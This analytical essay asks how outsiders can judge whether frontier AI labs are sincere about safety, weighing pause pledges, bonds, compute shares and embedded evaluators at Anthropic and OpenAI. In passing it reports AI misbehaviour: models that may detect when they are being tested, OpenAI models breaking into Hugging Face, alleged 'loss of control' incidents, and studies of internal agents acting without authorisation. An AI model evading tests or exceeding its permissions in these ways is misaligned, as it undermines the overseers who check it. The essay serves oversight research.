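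The threshold for "highly capable" is very demanding. A model must be able to automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large and excellent research teams in fields that matter to international security. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research, by asking whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April 2026, it clarified that this means doubling the pace of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, it added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

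The promise favours continuing development when Anthropic is uncertain about its lead. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and it can resume once it no longer believes its lead is significant. Because rivals keep their unreleased models secret, clear evidence may be rare and doubt common. The appendix doesn't specify how many months count as "soon" or as a significant lead. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to know whether the promise applies and will have to use its best judgement.

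The appendix names no outside judge. Under the rest of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on what the company then develops or deploys. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust probably would not have to approve the decision, because that requirement depends on a comparison with rivals' risks, and a lab that is well ahead has no comparable rival. An outside firm reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks procedure, not whether the company made the right decision.

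Staff may be a better check. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. If each of the 200 had an independent 1% chance of speaking up about a false claim, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chance could be much lower.

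Even perfect enforcement wouldn't make this promise very informative when a lab signs it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the lab ever reaches the threshold with a clear lead, and that an insincere lab would lose 8 from the delay. Its expected loss is 2.4, less than the 6 it gains from being believed, so it signs, intending to comply. The chance would have to be above 75% to deter it. A deposit would work much better if the lab paid it on reaching the threshold, when the delay was certain and about to begin.

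The delay itself could be very informative at that point. A lab with the first model able to double the pace of AI progress would have a lot to lose by waiting, and little risk of being displaced while it was ahead. One commenter on the fictional halt imagined a company with a two-month lead. It loses perhaps $2 billion a day in value while its researchers try one repair after another, starting with the cheapest. After a month they have several versions of the model, and everybody is eager to release one, but the test results are inconclusive because the model may be able to detect when it is being tested. An insincere lab would release one then, and so might a sincere lab that had talked itself into optimism. An outside judge with authority over the deposit would be most useful in those last few weeks.

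The same appendix contains a second promise to delay. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own such models until its safeguards are at least as good. Displacement is a weak excuse there too, since the rivals who would take its place are careful. But the promise applies only if all of them are careful, so one reckless company could keep it from taking effect. In version 3.4, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

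### Shares and bonds

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. These pledges are quite good evidence that the people who made them don't care only about getting rich. They are weaker evidence about what the company would do, because its investors made no such pledge and founders can want power or fame as well as money.

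The founders' pledges to donate their wealth reduce what a halt would cost them personally. Suppose a founder has shares worth 100 and expects a long halt to cut their value by 30%. She would lose 30 if she kept them all, but only 6 if she gave 80% away. Her chosen charities would lose the other 24, however, and if she cares about them she may be nearly as reluctant to stop as if she had kept all the shares.

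Founders could send a stronger signal by putting shares in escrow, to be forfeited if the company broke a stated safety promise. The deposit's value would grow with the company's, as Patell and Guest recommend. The deposit would have to be large, because breaking the promise might raise the price of the shares the founders kept. If it raised the price by 30%, they would have to forfeit slightly more than 23% of their shares to end up worse off, because the remaining 77% would be worth about as much as all of them were before.

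Shares that a founder has already promised to charity make poor collateral, because she would hardly notice the loss if they were forfeited to similar charities. The deposit would have to come from shares she means to keep, or be forfeited to a recipient she wouldn't have chosen, such as the public treasury.

A cash bond from the company would be simpler, and other industries already use them. Mining companies, for example, often have to post bonds that pay for restoring the land if they don't do it themselves. A lab could buy its bond from an insurer, which would pay out after a breach and then claim the money back from the lab. The insurer would charge more if it doubted the lab's word or its ability to repay, so outsiders could use the price as a rough second opinion from somebody with money at risk. Whoever receives a forfeited bond shouldn't also judge the breach, since they would profit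 from finding one. A safety charity would be a sensible recipient, because a sincere lab would mind less if it lost the money to one after being wrongly found in breach.

Bonds work best for promises that an arbitrator can easily check, such as a promise not to start a training run above a given size before 1 June. They are poorly suited to a promise to keep catastrophic risk low, because the arbitrator would have to settle a question that experts disagree about, and would probably make more mistakes than a sincere lab could accept.

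### A share of computing power

A lab can also promise computing power, which is often scarcer than money. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, a problem it called superalignment. It promised to give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips and never came close to giving it the 20%.

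The promise would have been hard to enforce. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of it. OpenAI could also have left most of the spending until the fourth year without clearly breaking its word. Nobody held a deposit, and no outsider had the job of checking. None of this proves that OpenAI was insincere in 2023, because a lab that meant the promise could still have given in when its product teams ran short of chips. But an insincere lab would also have been happy to make the promise, since it could attract idealistic researchers and lose very little by letting them down.

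A better version would take the decision away from the lab. The company that owns the data centre could reserve the agreed share of computing power for the safety team, and outside researchers could use whatever the team left idle. The lab would then gain nothing by under-resourcing its own team, and there might be little need for a separate deposit.

The lab could still relabel ordinary work as safety work. Suppose an insincere lab loses 8 by reserving the share if the safety team uses all of it for research with no commercial value. If half of it goes to work the lab would have done anyway, the lab loses only 4, so it signs. An auditor would need a definition of safety research narrow enough to prevent this, and researchers don't agree on one.

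GovAI makes a more modest suggestion, that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety plans that came with version 3.0. Anthropic currently sets the goals and judges its own progress. In April 2026, it reported that it had met its goal of launching ambitious "moonshot" security projects, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A company can launch a project and then assign almost nobody to it, so a minimum would be a real improvement. GovAI describes such commitments as relatively low-cost, which makes them easier to ask for but also easier for an insincere lab to accept. They would therefore help more with keeping a lab to its plans than with finding out whether it is sincere.

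Outsiders could also learn from a reserved share what a lab has found. Sawada and colleagues show that a state gains if, before it knows how much it will care about a dispute, it fixes a rule linking its later resolve to visible actions. The actions can then involve little sacrifice, because the rule gives them their meaning. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated systems as ways to make such a rule binding. A lab could arrange for its reserved share to double automatically whenever a model failed a stated safety test. Rivals and governments would then learn about the failure even if the lab preferred to keep quiet. They would learn more about the model than about the lab's motives, although a lab that expected to hide bad results would have a good reason not to agree to the arrangement.

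## Could giving outsiders access and authority tell the two apart?

A lab can let outsiders inspect its work without pausing any of it. If the outsiders can publish bad news, granting access is riskier for a lab with more to hide, so perhaps only a sincere lab would do it. By December 2026 Anthropic had given one evaluator something close to this kind of access, and OpenAI had agreed to a narrower version.

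### Why access costs one lab more than the other

In the signing game, being believed was worth 4 to a sincere lab and 6 to an insincere one. Suppose inspectors would find serious misconduct, such as hidden test results, at a sincere lab 20% of the time and at an insincere lab 70% of the time, and that public exposure lowers either lab's payoff by 10. The sincere lab expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than the 4 it gains from being believed, so it lets inspectors in. The insincere lab refuses because it expects to lose 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than the 6 it would gain.

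Displacement hardly matters with inspection, because the lab keeps training its models while the inspectors work. A sincere lab that would turn down a pause pledge can therefore accept inspection, and a lab that refuses inspection can't plausibly give displacement, its best excuse for refusing a pause, as the reason. Suppose 80% of sincere labs and 20% of insincere ones would accept. An outsider who thought a lab had a 50% chance of being sincere would raise that estimate to 80% if the lab accepted and lower it to 20% if it refused. With either kind of pause pledge, acceptance and refusal are unlikely to both be this informative.

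But the terms have to be strict. If the lab can suppress the worst findings, so that the loss from exposure is only 3, the expected loss falls to 0.6 for the sincere lab and 2.1 for the insincere one, and both accept. Much smaller concessions would have the same effect. Even with the loss from exposure at 10, the insincere lab's expected loss would fall below 6 if it could suppress just over one finding in seven, or choose a more lenient inspector who finds its misconduct only half the time.

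### From promises to contracts

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

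On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody had settled who would fund these outsiders, how much they could see, or whom they would report to. Signing is very weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere lab could make such a promise while giving up almost nothing, and all six companies signed. A refusal might have been more informative, but perhaps mainly about the company's relations with the president.

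The labs then had to negotiate terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anyone who gave the labs credit for their promises in September did so before the most important terms had been set.

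Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would have more limited roles. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

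| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the outsiders may see | Can they publish without consent? | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, with some exclusions | Yes, apart from narrow redactions | Six METR staff had access by mid-October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it | Material for a narrow review | No | Reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report in October |
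| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it and pays | Still under discussion in October | Still under discussion in October | Early stage |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI chose them, and METR takes no payment | Selected models, data and staff, varying by assessor | Apollo can, with redactions and limits on what staff tell it | First phase agreed in November |
| White House accord | Each company chooses | Left open | Left open | Anthropic and OpenAI both cite it in announcing their evaluators |

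### What can the evaluators see and publish?

METR's terms at Anthropic are fairly strong. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's six staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing what they cover.

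OpenAI's assessors have less access. METR wanted to study the company's models broadly, but its first assessment covers only the largest reinforcement learning run. METR does set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

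He is glad OpenAI did this at all and considers the four assessors good choices, but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman pledged. He also notices that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's answer that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That answer is reasonable for a pilot, but less convincing because Anthropic had agreed to broader access a month earlier.

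Apollo's contract lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. This discourages suppression, because readers at least know that something is missing. But they still can't tell whether OpenAI was hiding misconduct or protecting a trade secret, as a sincere lab might also do.

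Good access also achieves little if evaluators miss the evidence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt described the agents' work as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize from test results to other settings. If such problems cut the chance of finding misconduct at an insincere lab from 70% to 50%, that lab would expect to lose only 5 and would accept inspection.

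### Reviews that Anthropic didn't have to commission

Anthropic let outsiders review some of its safety claims well before September. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that describes the dangers its models pose and its reasons for going ahead. Under version 3.0 of its scaling policy, as GovAI describes it, an outside review is required only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the Risk Report significantly redacted. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, who must have no major conflicts of interest and get a complete or nearly complete copy. In February 2026, it said that none of its current models required a review.

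Anthropic asked for reviews anyway. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed whether the redactions were justified. Its review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

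These reviews are better evidence of sincerity than compliance with a rule would be, because Anthropic was not required to have them. They are still rather weak evidence, because the reviewers found no emergency, so nobody knows how the company would treat a reviewer who was about to announce one. Reviews of this kind also rely on the company not lying to the reviewer.

Other labs have accepted similar scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without authorisation. The companies let METR test internal models and could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. Because all four took part, participation can't show which of them are sincere about safety, although it gave outsiders more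 information about each.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays?

In every arrangement so far, the lab has chosen its own evaluator, and an insincere lab would look for one that was friendly, short of staff or easily impressed. A lab with a lot to hide has no obvious reason to choose METR, which has criticised redactions and published unwelcome findings about several companies.

Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most evaluators. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for its evaluation work, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR depends on labs for access, which it can't get elsewhere. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report may soften the report without anyone asking it to.

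Accenture's position is more awkward. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Tom's Guide also describes the $1 billion differently from The American Conservative, reporting that each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety over five years, not that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion to evaluate it.

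How much Anthropic pays Accenture matters less than their business relationship, because outsiders will learn little from Accenture's approval if withholding it could lose the firm a valuable client. Anthropic could fix this fairly cheaply by paying into a fund that an independent body uses to hire evaluators, and a lab with little to hide should have no great objection.

### Staff who speak out

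Employees often know where evaluators should look for misconduct. Suppose an insincere lab would lose 10 if its misconduct were found, and evaluators working alone would find it half the time. The lab expects to lose 5 and accepts the evaluators. If employees who could speak safely would tell evaluators about 40% of what they would otherwise miss, the chance of discovery rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. The lab then expects to lose 7 and refuses. Letting employees talk can therefore determine whether a lab's willingness to grant access is evidence of its sincerity.

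Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its scaling policy. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

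Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. But an employee with something embarrassing to report may not want the company to know that an assessor asked for them by name.

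In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the dismissals, but if Balesni is right that his former colleagues are afraid, evaluators will hear less from them either way.

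A lab could make a much stronger offer by letting any employee talk to evaluators in private and agreeing to pay a large sum if an outside arbitrator found that it had punished someone for doing so. An insincere lab would have much more to fear from this than a sincere one. A sincere lab would still worry about leaks, but it could limit these conversations to evaluators who had already signed confidentiality agreements.

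### Who could stop a training run?

None of the reported terms lets evaluators stop anything. METR can warn the public that a training run looks dangerous, but Anthropic decides whether to continue. A lab could go further and let independent trustees or directors halt a run.

This might appeal even to a sincere lab that fears displacement, because trustees could consider what rivals were doing before deciding whether to stop it. In the signing game, such a lab lost 10 by stopping, and the insincere lab lost 12. Suppose trustees would stop the sincere lab 20% of the time and the insincere one 60% of the time, because it takes more risks. The sincere lab then expects to lose 2 and grants them the power, while the insincere lab expects to lose 7.2 and refuses. But if the insincere lab can appoint trustees who would stop it only 40% of the time, it expects to lose 4.8 and grants them the power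 too.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports. This gives them a chance to object, but it is much weaker than a standing power to halt training. GovAI suggests requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level. That would add a real check, although a dangerous model may do harm inside the company before deployment. No frontier lab appears to have given people with no stake in its success a clear power to stop its training runs.

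People with formal authority may also be unable to enforce their decisions. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days after pressure from investors and staff. Trustees who tried to halt a valuable training run could expect similar pressure. They would need their own technical advice and a way to publish their reasons, or they might have to defend a decision that nobody else understood.

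A lab's power to end an arrangement weakens it in much the same way. Suppose an insincere lab could anticipate half of all damaging reports and dismiss the evaluators first. It would then face a 35% chance of exposure, with a loss of 10, and a 35% chance of ending the arrangement and losing all 6 in goodwill. Its expected loss would be 3.5 + 2.1 = 5.6, still less than the 6 it gains by letting evaluators in. A fixed term would help, as would giving dismissed evaluators the right to publish what they had already found.

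### The case against Anthropic

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself. On this view, the comparison with bank supervisors is so misleading that Anthropic's plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

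Gyges wrote in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The company can now reply that it has no veto over METR's findings and that METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. It has also adopted some rules on independence, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. These answers address the fear that Anthropic would censor METR fairly well, but not the charge that Anthropic can end the arrangement. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because a government appoints them. Six people is also a small team for a company of Anthropic's size.

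The accusation of evading oversight seems too strong, though. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. It would be odd to demand this if the aim of inviting METR was to avoid regulation, although a company could do so while expecting that no such law would pass.

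Other critics doubt that Anthropic will keep to what it agrees. In 2023 it promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having defined ASL-4 as promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered specific warning tests, and that the removal appeared only in a linked document comparing the versions, not in the main list of changes on Anthropic's website.

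Anthropic disclosed the change, but in a place where few people would find it. Evaluators with a right to publish could make such changes easier to notice. If METR had been checking Anthropic's commitments in 2024, it could have reported this one in a sentence.

GovAI complains more broadly that Anthropic relies largely on self-reporting, even deciding what to redact, and so is "grading its own homework". Anthropic said in February that too few established organisations existed to review it more widely. GovAI thought the company could have helped create such organisations by committing to work with them. By December Anthropic had done some of this, and METR's access makes the complaint less serious.

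### Honest secrets

A sincere lab may have good reasons to keep evaluators out of some systems. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and giving more people access creates more ways for an attacker to get in. METR reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. In the example, inspection gives a sincere lab a net gain of 4 − 2 = 2, so the lab will refuse if the risk of leaks lowers its payoff by more than 2.

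An insincere lab will also claim to be protecting secrets. Outsiders can test this claim by asking whether the lab would allow access on its own hardware and premises, as Anthropic does with METR. A lab may be right to refuse even this for a particular system, but it should be able to explain what an evaluator could steal that an employee could not.

### If every lab let evaluators in

If a law required every lab to accept evaluators, or every lab accepted them to avoid looking guilty, accepting them would no longer reveal anything about a lab's motives. The labs might still become safer, because managers behave more carefully when they expect somebody to check. OpenAI's acceptance may already reveal little about its motives. It announced its assessors in the same week that California sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's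 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An insincere lab under that much pressure might well have accepted them too.

Readers could still use the evaluators' findings to tell sincere labs from insincere ones. On the original figures, a report of serious misconduct lowers the probability that a lab is sincere from 50% to 22%, while a clean report raises it to 73%. This works only if evaluators examine each lab equally thoroughly and can publish what they find. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has employee-like access at Anthropic and studies a single large training run at OpenAI. A clean report on OpenAI would therefore be weaker evidence of sincerity than a clean report on Anthropic.
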